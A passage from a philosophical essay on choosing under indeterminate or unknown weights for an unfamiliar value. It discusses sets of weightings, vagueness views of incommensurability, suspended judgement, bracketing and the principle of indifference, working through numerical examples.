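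The set in the running example has to contain whole weightings, not just each option's highest and lowest values. Suppose someone is torn between a Taiwanese restaurant, worth 3 on one value function and 1 on another, and an Indian restaurant, worth 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Both restaurants' values range from 1 to 3. A one-dollar discount at the Taiwanese restaurant makes it better than the same restaurant without the discount, but not better than the Indian one. The ranges alone cannot explain this difference, because they don't show which values belong to the same function.

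The number of value functions in a set does not show whether the theory behind it is imprecise. The unit and zero point of a value function are arbitrary, so even a perfectly precise theory corresponds to many functions. For example, V and 2V + 3 represent exactly the same judgements, so a set containing just these two functions reflects no imprecision.

Carr's solution is what she calls a "super-representor", which is a set of sets. Let U be a set of value functions, and let θ be any change of unit and zero point, meaning that it multiplies every value by the same positive number and then adds the same constant. The super-representor contains every set that results from applying one such θ to all the members of U together:

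[U] = {θ(U) : θ(x) = kx + c, with k > 0}

All the weightings in the set must change units together. In the running example, A leads B by 2.2 when w is 0.1, and B leads A by 5 when w is 1. If both weightings change to a unit half as large, the leads become 4.4 and 10, and the second is still about 2.3 times the first. If each weighting could have its own unit, someone could turn the lead of 2.2 into 22 and leave the lead of 5 alone, so comparing the two leads would be meaningless. Checking whether one option is better on every weighting does not require this comparison, but some rules for choosing among unranked options do.

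This representation also covers theories that only rank options. The set for such a theory contains every value function that puts the options in the right order, so its members have only that order in common. At the other extreme, a theory is fully precise if the members of its set differ only in unit and zero point. Carr doubts that many credible theories only rank options. Such a theory could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it could not treat the first difference as small and the second as enormous. Carr finds this absurd. She thinks it more plausible that theories include some, but not all, information about the distances between options.

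People can often make only rough comparisons on an unfamiliar dimension. Someone may be sure that a copy with no footage is worse off than one with some, and that a copy in constant terror is far worse off than both, but be unable to say anything more exact. A set of weightings can represent these judgements without invented scores, but it ranks fewer options. Carr notes that if a theory only ranks options, the usable rules for choosing are extremely permissive.

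When several values have indeterminate weights, it also matters which combinations of weights the set contains. Suppose an option brings 7 familiar units and 4 units of each of two unfamiliar kinds, and each unfamiliar kind has a weight between 0.1 and 1. If the set contains every combination of the two weights, the option is worth between 7.8 and 15 and is unranked against A. But if the person has reason to think the two weights always add up to 1.1, the option is worth 11.4 on every weighting and beats A, although each weight still has the same range.

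Carr shows that including every combination is not a neutral choice. In one of her examples, a person is sure that either generosity or thrift adds to the value of an act, though it is indeterminate by how much. A small gift for a friend is both generous and thrifty. The alternative is neither generous nor thrifty, but brings slightly more happiness. Including every combination means including one that gives generosity and thrift no weight, so the gift is no longer clearly better. Carr prefers to start from local judgements about how the options might compare, and keep only the combinations that fit those judgements.

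### Conflicts of value as indeterminacy

Broome and Williams give a reason why sets of weightings might be the correct description even of someone who has thought everything through. They hold that when values conflict, it is often indeterminate which option is best. Williams's choice between the two charity shops can be put in numbers. Giving to the arts charity brings 20 units of artistic value, and giving to the homelessness charity brings 25 units of relief from suffering. The total is αx + (1 − α)y, where x is the artistic value, y is the relief from suffering, and α is the weight of art. Suppose α is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6:

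| | Arts charity | Homelessness charity |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | 8 | 15 |
| α = 0.6 | 12 | 10 |
| α = 0.4, with a bonus of 1 for arts | 9 | 15 |
| α = 0.6, with a bonus of 1 for arts | 13 | 10 |

The bonus would break a tie, but here it does not change the winner on any row. Williams concludes that indeterminacy predicts the result of the small-improvement test.

Broome's recent statement of the view is *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose in wartime France between staying with his mother and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey was safe enough, and staying would definitely be better if it was nearly hopeless. In some cases in between, neither is definitely better. Broome treats "better" there as vague, like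 "redder" when someone compares a shade of orange with a shade of purple. A vague word has many possible sharp meanings, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the running example, each weighting in the set is a sharpening.

On this view, it is too strong to say that neither A nor B is better. On every weighting, A is better, B is better or they are equal, so one of these three definitely holds, but it is not definite which. Broome calls this soft incommensurateness. Incommensurateness would be hard if it were definite that neither option was better and that they were not equally good. Broome argues that all cases are soft.

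One of his arguments is that as the student's journey becomes safer, leaving should compare more and more favourably with staying, even before it becomes definitely better. Sharpenings can explain this. In the running example, B beats the original A on all weightings above 0.375 but beats the improved A only on those above 0.4375. The second group is part of the first, so B compares less well with the improved A than with the original, although it is unranked against both. If the incommensurateness were hard, B would stand in the same relation to both versions of A, and any gradation would need some other explanation.

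Broome's other argument used what he called the collapsing principle. If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, because of an example from the philosopher Luke Elson. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must definitely not be large. Broome thinks the example is contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. The vagueness view can do without it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues, without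 using the principle, that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of such choices.

Chang objects that hard choices leave a doubt that vague cases do not. Suppose Jack has to classify everyone as bald or not bald, and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can decide arbitrarily and think no more about it. But someone who has chosen between her debts and her village may go on wondering whether she did the right thing, which Chang calls a resolutional remainder.

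Williams replies that Jack isn't troubled because nothing important depends on his decision. In Williams's own example, Alpha steps into a machine that scrambles her mind and body so much that there is no fact of the matter about whether Omega, who steps out, is the same person. Alpha will receive some luxuries, and must decide whether Omega or a stranger called Beta will do forced labour to pay for them. Omega's labour would be twice as hard and last twice as long. Alpha ought to choose Omega if they are the same person, because the luxuries are her own, and otherwise Beta, who would suffer less. It would be callous to toss a coin, and Alpha could reasonably keep wondering about her choice. Williams suggests that this is because she has to judge without any grounds, and knows that someone else in her position could reach the opposite judgement by the same method. She therefore has to regard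 her method as unreliable.

This answers Chang's example, but the proposal still depends on what vagueness is. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Williams points out that if they are right, there is a fact about how values add up, and uncertainty about it is much like any other uncertainty. The weight w would then have a definite value, and single credences about it would make sense again.

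### The edges of the set

If w is definite but unknown, the set has to represent the person's beliefs about w, and this use of sets faces a serious objection. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, starts with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that no single credence that the next object will be toothpaste would be justified, and that an onlooker should have a range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8. But Carr asks why the range should stop at 0.8 and not at 0.80001, since evidence too vague to support a single credence also seems too vague to support exact endpoints for a range.

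A defender of ranges could say that several ranges are acceptable, but then several single credences might be acceptable too. She could choose the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever she doesn't know the objective chances, but people hardly ever know those, and they can still reasonably be more confident of some things than others. Or she could give some credences in the range more weight than others, so that the range has no sharp edges. Carr thinks this is the best answer, but that it gives up the original idea. A set with weighted members looks just like a person's credences about which credence the evidence supports.

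Carr therefore proposes that the person have a single credence and be uncertain whether it is the right one. This need not make her overconfident. Someone may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin she knows to be fair and for a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, but three heads in a row should change her credence only for the second coin. In the same way, a person with a flat prior over w does not claim to know that w is 0.55. She can say that she has no idea what w is and would change her mind easily.

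This is a good answer to the charge that single credences express too much confidence, but it is less helpful when a person has to choose. On what Carr calls the most conservative view, she acts on the credence she has, and her doubts about whether it is rational make no further difference. If the mean of her credences about w were 0.3 instead of 0.55, A would beat B by 10 to 9.4. Carr does not say which credences are rational in such cases, and argues that it would be self-defeating to try. So the person's choice may still depend on a number she has no grounds for.

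The defenders of indeterminate belief also distinguish an arbitrary belief from an arbitrary description of a belief. A person may have no opinion about whether w is closer to 0.3 or to 0.8. A range from 0.1 to 1 roughly describes her state of mind, which has no exact limits. Replacing 0.1 with 0.11 would change the description without changing anything she thinks. But if she really has a mean weight of 0.55, she must prefer B when A is worth 11.39 and A when it is worth 11.41, so the arbitrary number affects what she believes about the options. If someone presses her for a best guess and she says 0.5, that guess is one more consideration to weigh, and she may not know how much to trust it.

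The edges of the range do affect some comparisons, however roughly she means them. An option (9.1, 8) beats A if w exceeds 0.1125, so it is unranked against A if the range starts at 0.1 and better than A if the range starts at 0.12. But errors at the edges do less harm than errors in a single weight. Widening the range may remove a ranking but never reverses one, whereas moving a single weight past 0.375 reverses the ranking of A and B. With a range, A and B stay unranked as long as 0.375 lies between the edges.

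Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that most people would find it unreasonable to have arbitrarily precise beliefs about many things, such as a credence of 0.50496847 that it will rain. If so, he thinks, the objections in principle to imprecise beliefs fail, and the only question left is how imprecise to be. But a little imprecision is much easier to accept than a lot. Carr allows that human minds may be too coarse for perfectly exact credences, just as someone's pain might be between 0.2 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would not be spread over the whole scale. She disputes the claim that vague evidence requires vague beliefs, which the rain example does not establish.

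Indeterminate evidence doesn't imply that a rational person must have indeterminate credences either. Suppose someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer arrives in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether payment is due, but the promise doesn't require an indeterminate payment. Carr argues that it may likewise be indeterminate which credence is rational, even if a rational person always has a single one.

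This argument is about beliefs and doesn't undermine Carr's own use of sets for values. If there is no fact about whether w is 0.3 or 0.8, a person who uses only one weight is wrong about the value of B, however much they doubt their own credences. The case for a set of weightings is therefore strongest where w is indeterminate. Where w is definite but unknown, a set still avoids unsupported rankings, but Carr's alternative, a single credence held with doubts about it, is also a serious option.

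In both cases, the person has to decide how wide the set should be, and she may have no intuition about that either. Suppose she lets w be anything from −1 to 10. The option (9, 12), which beat A on every weighting in the original set, is now worth anything from −3 to 129, so it is unranked against A as well. As the set grows, the only rankings sure to remain are between options with the same number of unfamiliar units, because w doesn't affect how they compare. A very wide set may also be hard to narrow by learning.

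## The case for suspending judgement

A person who can exclude hardly any value of w may doubt that she should assign it values at all, and suspend judgement instead. "Suspending judgement" can mean at least four things. She may have no attitude to w because she has never thought about it. She may have thought about it and settled on a neutral attitude. She may have a vacuous set, which is a set of weightings that excludes nothing. Or she may have a policy of setting the unfamiliar dimension aside when she chooses, whatever she believes about it.

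### Having no view and taking a neutral one

Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that lacking a belief is not enough for suspending judgement. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Having thought about the question is not enough either. Suppose a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970, but the plumber calls and he forgets about it. He has considered the question and has no belief about the answer, but he stopped thinking about it without suspending judgement. An arachnophobe may refuse to form any belief about spiders' eyesight because he cannot bear to think about spiders. He is avoiding the subject rather than suspending judgement, like someone who finds the copied mind too upsetting to consider.

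Friedman argues against the view that suspending judgement requires lacking a belief for the right kind of reason, such as a shortage of evidence. Friedman's counterexample is a man who is agnostic about Martians because he thinks nobody can find out whether they exist. NASA then announces a test that could settle the question, but it has no results yet. The man no longer has his original reason for lacking a belief, but he is still agnostic. Friedman concludes that suspending judgement involves an attitude of its own, which expresses the person's indecision.

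Friedman later argues, in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), that suspended judgement is an attitude towards a question, not towards its possible answers. Someone who has never heard of sulphur can suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of, although she cannot understand some of the answers. This is an advantage when values are unfamiliar. A flat prior and a set of weightings both require a list or range of possible weights, but a person can suspend judgement about how much a strange experience matters without one. She must still understand the question, so neolithic people could not suspend judgement about values for which they had no concepts.

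Friedman also compares suspending judgement to curiosity, because both involve some interest in finding the answer. The philosopher Matthew McGrath objects that someone may suspend judgement and stop inquiring because she expects to make no progress. Friedman replies that a curious person need not be investigating anything either.

Suspending judgement about a claim differs from having a middling credence in it. Someone with no idea about w may be undecided about whether it lies between 0.3 and 0.31, and equally undecided about whether it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. But a flat prior from 0.1 to 1 gives the narrow range a credence of about 0.01 and the wide one about 0.67. *Suspending belief in credal accounts* (2024) argues that every attempt to define suspension in terms of credences faces serious problems.

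Setting a dimension aside is also different, because it is an action rather than a state of mind. *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (Flamini, 2024) describes a kind of suspension compatible with belief. For example, a juror may believe a confession but disregard it because the judge has excluded it. Likewise, someone may think that w is probably positive and still leave the unfamiliar dimension out of her decision.

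### The Pyrrhonian view

The Pyrrhonian sceptics of ancient Greece suspended judgement about all values. Sextus Empiricus, the physician whose books are the main source for their views, pointed out that nothing seems good to everyone in the way that fire feels hot to everyone. Customs differ, and philosophers disagree even about whether pleasure is good. For each argument that something is good by nature, the sceptic finds an opposing argument that seems equally strong, so she suspends judgement about whether anything is good or bad by nature. Sextus thought this brought peace of mind, because people who believe that pain is bad by nature suffer from that belief as well as from the pain itself.

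Critics said that someone who suspends judgement could not act. Sextus answered that she follows appearances. She eats when hungry, keeps to her country's laws and customs, and practises the skills she has learned. *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief* similarly argues that a sceptic will jump out of the way of a carriage, although she will be less surprised than other people if it turns into a rooster.

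A Pyrrhonian has no view about familiar units either, so she cannot judge that option A (10, 0) is better than option B (7, 8) in any respect. She would probably still choose A, because her feelings and customs draw her towards familiar goods and she has none about unfamiliar ones. Her method therefore helps her least with values like w. It also requires opposing arguments that seem equally strong, but someone with no intuition about w may have no arguments, or arguments she cannot compare. Suspending judgement about w alone is easier to defend.

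### Norton's argument against probabilities

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) argues that no probability can represent complete ignorance. He accepts the principle of indifference, and thinks its paradoxes arise only because people also assume that degrees of belief must be probabilities.

In his main example, someone is waiting for a coded message about land and sea. There are two code books, and each number has opposite meanings in them. For instance, 6 means "sea" in one and "not sea" in the other. She considers how strongly to believe the claim that each number stands for in the first book, then learns that the second is in use. If she is completely ignorant, she has no reason to change her degree of belief in the claim that 6 stands for. She must therefore believe a claim and its negation to the same degree.

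Norton adds that a claim cannot have more support than something it entails. Let [C] be the degree of belief in C, and suppose that C entails D. Then "not D" entails "not C", so:

[C] ≤ [D] = [not D] ≤ [not C] = [C]

All four degrees of belief must be equal. Norton extends the argument to claims that do not entail each other and concludes that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, I, in every claim that could be either true or false.

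Suppose someone has no idea whether an unfamiliar experience is good, bad or neutral. Norton would assign the same value, I, to each possibility, and also to "good or neutral". But probabilities are additive, so the probability of "good or neutral" is the sum of the probabilities of "good" and "neutral". If all three of these probabilities are I, then I = 2I, so I is 0. The probabilities of "good", "bad" and "neutral" then add up to 0, when they should add up to 1.

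*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) gives an example of what goes wrong when people use probabilities anyway. Someone who has no idea how many words there are in *The Tempest* might spread her credence evenly over 20,000 possible numbers. If she then learned that the answer is 16,633, to which she had given a credence of 1 in 20,000, she would have no reason to be surprised. But she should be very surprised to learn that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film. A low probability does not show whether she thinks something is unlikely or just has no idea.

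In a passage collected under *indifference principle*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson calls being able to treat a claim as a matter of risk "a cognitive achievement", and objects that principles of indifference make it trivial. The flat prior in the running example illustrates his point, because it turns having no intuition about w into a credence of 0.69 that B is better than A.

However, Norton's argument is about complete ignorance. He allows equal probabilities when someone knows enough to say which possibilities to treat equally, and a person who knows that w lies between 0.1 and 1 is not completely ignorant. Also, his degree I is not a number, so it can't be used to calculate the expected value of B. He gives a reason to reject the calculation behind the flat prior but offers no other way to choose.

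### How much of this a set can capture

Benétreau-Dupin replies that sets of probability functions satisfy most of Norton's conditions. The set of all probability functions gives "good", "not good" and "good or neutral" the same range, from 0 to 1. But no evidence can narrow this range, so he prefers smaller sets. In one of his examples, three functions each give a probability of 0.9 to a different one of the three possibilities and 0.05 to each of the others. The probability of "good" then ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and those of "not good" and "good or neutral" both range from 0.1 to 0.95.

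These ranges overlap so much that a cautious person may treat the three claims alike. Under a rule called interval dominance, she favours one claim over another only if its lowest probability is above the other's highest. But every function in the set still gives "good or neutral" a higher probability than "good", and less demanding rules would let her favour it for that reason. Benétreau-Dupin accepts that his sets lack some of the symmetry between claims and their negations that Norton wants. This seems a small loss, because "good or neutral" is true whenever "good" is true and may be true when "good" is not, so even someone with no evidence can see that it is the safer claim.

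Norton also objects that ignorance means having no beliefs, and that a set of probability functions represents someone as having many beliefs at once. Benétreau-Dupin answers that the set represents a single state, and that the person believes only what all its functions have in common. If they have nothing in common, she has no opinion. He adds that it is unclear how a person whose degree of belief is I, Norton's value for ignorance, could learn anything, whereas each function in a set can change in the usual way when evidence comes in.

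### Choosing without a view

A person who suspends judgement about w can still act. She can compare options that have the same number of unfamiliar units. For other choices, she can look for more evidence or leave the decision to someone else, as a machine might defer to people. If she has to choose now, she can set the unfamiliar dimension aside, which favours A over B by 10 to 7.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into bracketing, a theory of choice designed for effects that nobody can foresee. Its example, from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, is a choice between a charity that protects children against malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. As in Greaves's bed-net example, the effects on population are uncertain, and a larger population may use up natural resources that future generations need.

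The table gives expected values for each beneficiary. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the money goes to the wish charity, and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if it goes to the malaria charity. The paper starts this range at 0.3, but future generations would then never do better with the malaria charity. The range here starts at 0.2 because the example only works if they do better at some probabilities and worse at others.

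| | Malaria charity | Wish charity |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 20 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 30 | 6 |

The totals do not settle which charity is better. In what Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up bracketing, the donor ignores every beneficiary for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and adds up the rest. She therefore ignores future generations, and the malaria charity comes out ahead by 10 to 1. This fits the common-sense view that people should act on the effects they understand.

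Bottom-up bracketing has a serious flaw: it can recommend an option that is certain to produce a lower total. Suppose that the outcome depends on an event whose probability could be anything. Option X gives three people 1, 10 and 0 if the event happens, and 1, 0 and 10 if it does not. Option Y gives them 0, 0 and 20 if the event happens, and 0, 20 and 0 if it does not. In either case, the total is 11 for X and 20 for Y. But it is indeterminate which option is better for the second person, and also for the third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores both of them and recommends X, because it is better by 1 for the first person.

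Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. The agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is determinate. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. Y is determinately better for the three people together, so it ranks higher. In the charity example, the largest such group consists of the two children, so the malaria charity still ranks higher.

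### Applying bracketing to weights

Kollin and colleagues assume that the agent knows how good each outcome is for each beneficiary, on a scale common to all beneficiaries. A person who does not know w lacks this information. At the end of their paper, Kollin and colleagues suggest that bracketing might also apply to imprecise weights on reasons and to conflicts between different values, but they do not work out how. The obvious way is to replace beneficiaries with value dimensions and probability functions with weightings.

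On this approach, bracketing does not favour A in the original running example. Bracketing sets a dimension aside only if the person is unsure whether it is good or bad, not just how much it matters. If w is between 0.1 and 1, B is better than A on the unfamiliar dimension by between 0.8 and 8 familiar units. The person knows that B is better on this dimension, though not by how much, so bracketing keeps it. A is better on the familiar dimension, and the comparison across both dimensions is indeterminate, so both versions of bracketing leave A and B unranked.

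Suppose instead that w could be anything from −1 to 1. B's 8 unfamiliar units are then worth between −8 and 8, and B's total value is between −1 and 15. Both versions of bracketing now ignore the unfamiliar dimension and recommend A. This range for w is plausible for the copied mind that has only footage of its past, since an outsider may not know whether that condition is good or bad.

The limits of the range can matter a great deal. If w is between 0.4 and 1, B is better than A on every weighting. If the person then decides that w could be as low as −0.1, under bracketing she should ignore the unfamiliar dimension and choose A. Widening the range never reverses a ranking with an ordinary set of weightings, and it is hard to believe that a slight chance that something is bad should do so here.

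Another problem is that bracketing can produce cycles. Suppose there are two unfamiliar dimensions, each with a weight between −1 and 2, and the person knows that the two weights add up to 1. She compares three options:

| Option | Familiar units | First unfamiliar kind | Second unfamiliar kind | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 6 | 0 | −5 to 13 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

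R is better than P on every weighting. Q is unranked against both P and R, so top-down bracketing compares it with each using only what is determinate. This ranks P above Q by 2 to 1 and Q above R by 1 to 0, so the three rankings form a cycle. Kollin and colleagues find similar cycles in their own setting. They reply that bracketing can be a theory about what to choose, not about which option is better, and that a suitable rule could permit all three options when all three are available.

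Bottom-up bracketing satisfies the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden argues that this principle leads to cycles of betterness and so must be false. He thinks it goes wrong because options that are unranked for one person are not tied, so a small advantage for someone else need not make one option better overall. Kollin and colleagues object that this begs the question, because on their view a beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate provides no reason to favour either option.

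They defend bracketing by arguing that it gives intuitively satisfactory answers in cases like the two charities. This argument is harder to apply to weights. Many people feel that they should save the child and set aside speculation about the distant future, but few have a similar feeling about the copied mind's memories.

The method's result also depends on how the person divides up an outcome. Dividing it by person is natural, and *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the bottom-up version as a response centred on persons. Value dimensions are harder to separate. If the person in the last example had treated the two unfamiliar kinds of value as one dimension, bottom-up bracketing would have ranked R above P. Because she treats them as separate, she has to ignore both and choose P, although P is worse than R on every weighting.

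### Is this just a weight of zero?

Leaving a dimension out of the sum gives it a weight of zero, which is the objection raised earlier. If a person believes that w is between 0.1 and 1 but always leaves out the unfamiliar dimension, she will choose A over (9, 12), by 10 to 9, although she knows that (9, 12) is better.

She could avoid this by first comparing the options on every weighting, and ignoring the unfamiliar dimension only if this leaves them unranked. She would then choose (9, 12) over A, and A over B. But she would choose an option with fewer familiar units only if it is better when w is 0.1, the weight least favourable to it. So her policy amounts to giving the unfamiliar dimension the lowest weight she has not excluded.

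If the range runs from −1 to 1, the objection is correct as it stands. An option with fewer familiar units cannot be better on every weighting, because it is worse when w is 0. Bracketing therefore always ranks options by their familiar units alone, just as a weight of zero would.

A flat prior from −1 to 1 leads to the same choices, because the mean of w is zero. The expected value of B is then 7 + 8 × 0 = 7, which is less than A's 10. This agreement depends on the range being symmetrical. With a flat prior from −1 to 2, the mean is 0.5 and the expected value of B rises to 11, so B is chosen, but someone who uses bracketing still chooses A. Even with the symmetrical range, the two approaches differ if the person cares about more than expected value.

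The two approaches can differ if she is averse to risk. Suppose A's rival is (10.3, 8), which is better by 0.3 familiar units. Both approaches favour the rival if she maximises expected value. But with w between −1 and 1, the rival's total value could be anything from 2.3 to 18.3. A cautious person might instead maximise the expected square root of total value, which gives losses more importance than equal gains. With a flat prior, the rival is then worth as much to her as a certain 9.7, so she chooses A.

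Someone who sets the dimension aside has no spread of values to be cautious about. She would even choose (10.1, 1000) over A, although the total value of (10.1, 1000) could be anything from about −990 to 1,010. To take account of the danger, she would have to bring back the weights she had set aside.

The approaches also differ on how much inquiry is worth. Suppose the person with the flat prior could find out what w is before choosing between A and B. She has a credence of about 0.31 that w is above 0.375, in which case she would switch to B and gain 2.5 familiar units on average. The information is therefore worth about 0.31 × 2.5, or 0.78 familiar units. It would be worth nothing to someone certain that w is zero.

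A person who suspends judgement falls between these two. If Friedman is right, she has some interest in the answer, but she has no way to calculate how much she should give up for it. Friedman (2017) observes in *Why Suspend Judging?* that philosophers have said little about the purpose of suspending judgement, and keeping a question open is a plausible one. Bracketing does not guarantee that she will act on this interest. Kollin and colleagues admit that their theory may not always recommend gathering information, even when this seems required.

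Finally, the approaches differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose the person with the flat prior learns something that is nine times as likely if w is positive as if it is negative. Her credence that w is positive rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected value of w rises from 0 to 0.4. This raises B's expected value to 10.2, so she switches from A to B. If she instead uses bracketing with a set of weightings, she still chooses A, because the evidence has not excluded negative weights. This seems stubborn, since she now has good evidence that the unfamiliar dimension is valuable.

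If she learns that w is not negative, her flat prior now covers the range from 0 to 1, and B beats A by 11 to 10. Under bracketing, the unfamiliar dimension counts again, so A and B become unranked. Only someone with a fixed policy of ignoring the dimension would still have to choose A.

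## Whether equal weighting depends on units and descriptions

To spread credence evenly, one needs a scale or a list of possibilities, and there are usually several ways to measure or list the same possibilities. The philosopher of science van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and asks how likely it is that a cube's edge is under 1 cm. An even spread over lengths gives 1/2. But a cube with an edge under 1 cm also has faces under 1 cm², and faces can be as large as 4 cm², so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cm³, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8.

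One can say that the problem is badly posed until someone specifies which quantity is evenly distributed. Van Fraassen replies that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was supposed to supply that information.

### Changing the scale

Instead of the weight w, a person could equally well think about the exchange rate r = 1/w, the number of unfamiliar units it takes to match one familiar unit. If w lies between 0.1 and 1, r lies between 1 and 10, and someone with no intuition about w has none about r either. If she puts a flat prior over r instead of w, the mean of w is the average of 1/r:

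E[w] = (1/9) ∫₁¹⁰ (1/r) dr = (ln 10)/9 ≈ 0.256

Option B (7, 8) is then worth 7 + 8 × 0.256 = 9.05 on average, so option A (10, 0) wins. With a flat prior over w, B won by 11.4 to 10. The person's credence that B is better also falls, from 0.69 to 0.19. Both changes occur because a flat prior over r puts half its probability on values from 5.5 to 10, which correspond to weights between 0.1 and 0.18.

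She can't be even-handed on both scales at once. A flat prior over w puts half her credence on w being above 0.55, and a flat prior over r puts half on w being below 0.18. To satisfy both, she would have to be certain that w does not lie between 0.18 and 0.55.

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1973) thought he could rescue the principle from problems of this kind. He discusses a puzzle in which someone drops a long straw onto a circle. If the straw crosses the circle, how likely is the part inside to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads credence evenly over the straw's distance from the centre, the points where it crosses the edge, or the position of the midpoint of the part inside. Jaynes observes that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's exact size or position,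 so a small change in either should make no difference to the answer, and only 1/2 meets this condition. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted his solution closely.

He advises being indifferent between problems, not between events. Someone who knows equally much about two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. Drory (2015) disputes that this settles even the straw puzzle. One can apply the symmetries in several ways, depending on how one imagines the straws being thrown, and they don't yield a single answer.

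In earlier work, Jaynes applied the same idea to an unknown scale. Two observers are estimating how often some event happens, but their watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and should have the same prior, even though their numbers for any rate differ by a constant factor. The only prior that allows this is flat in the logarithm of the rate. It gives equal credence to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. Applied to weights, it makes a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 as likely as one between 0.5 and 1.

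This gets rid of the conflict between w and r. The logarithm of r is just minus the logarithm of w, so a prior that is flat in one is flat in the other. Between 0.1 and 1, the density of w is 1/(w ln 10), and its mean is:

E[w] = ∫ w × 1/(w ln 10) dw = 0.9/ln 10 ≈ 0.391

B is worth 10.13 and narrowly beats A.

Van Fraassen uses an example about wine and water to argue that such successes don't last. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half is water is 0.27 if the prior is flat in the logarithm of water's share of the total, but 0.5 if it is flat in the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water. The answers differ because a prior that is flat in the logarithm stays so when a quantity is multiplied by a constant, but not when a constant is added, and converting a ratio into a share involves addition. Jaynes admitted that he did not see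 how to apply his method unambiguously to this problem. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries.

People often express weights as shares too. If the two weights must add up to 1, the unfamiliar dimension's share is s = w/(1 + w), which lies between 1/11 and 1/2. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of s gives w a mean of 0.351. B is then worth 9.81, so A is again the better option.

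A defender of Jaynes has a better answer here than in the case of the glass. Measuring the liquid in fluid ounces changes neither the ratio nor the share. But measuring the unfamiliar dimension in units half as large halves w and changes s by a more complicated rule. If the size of the unit is arbitrary, the prior should stay the same when the unit changes, and only a prior that is flat in log w meets this condition. Expressed in terms of the share, this prior has a density proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), the formula Jaynes also derived for a completely unknown probability of success.

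But a person who puts limits on w is not ignorant of its scale. If she drops the limits, the logarithmic prior covers every positive number, its total is infinite, and B has no expected value. If she keeps them, B's expected value depends heavily on the lower one. Moving it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces B's expected value from 10.13 to 8.72, while with a flat prior over w the same change only reduces it from 11.4 to 11.04. The method is also no use to someone who doubts whether the copied mind's condition matters, or whether it is good or bad, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

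### Changing the unit

Even someone who has settled on a prior still has to choose a unit in which to add up value. The calculations so far used familiar units. In unfamiliar units, A is worth 10/w and B is worth 7/w + 8. For any particular w, this makes no difference to which option is better. But it does make a difference to the averages. With the logarithmic prior, the mean of 1/w is:

E[1/w] = ∫ (1/w) × 1/(w ln 10) dw = 9/ln 10 ≈ 3.91

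A is therefore worth 39.1 unfamiliar units, and B is worth 7 × 3.91 + 8 = 35.4. B is worth more in familiar units and A is worth more in unfamiliar ones, although the person's credences are the same in both cases.

| Prior | Credence that B is better | A and B in familiar units | A and B in unfamiliar units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in w | 0.69 | 10 and 11.4 | 25.6 and 25.9 |
| Flat in log w | 0.43 | 10 and 10.13 | 39.1 and 35.4 |
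| Flat in r | 0.19 | 10 and 9.05 | 55 and 46.5 |

The two problems are closely related, because choosing a unit is in effect another way of choosing a prior. Converting to unfamiliar units divides all the values by w, which gives low weights more influence on the average. A flat prior over r also favours low weights, to exactly the same degree. The logarithmic prior with unfamiliar units therefore gives the same result as the flat prior over r with familiar units, and B is worth about 90% as much as A in both cases.

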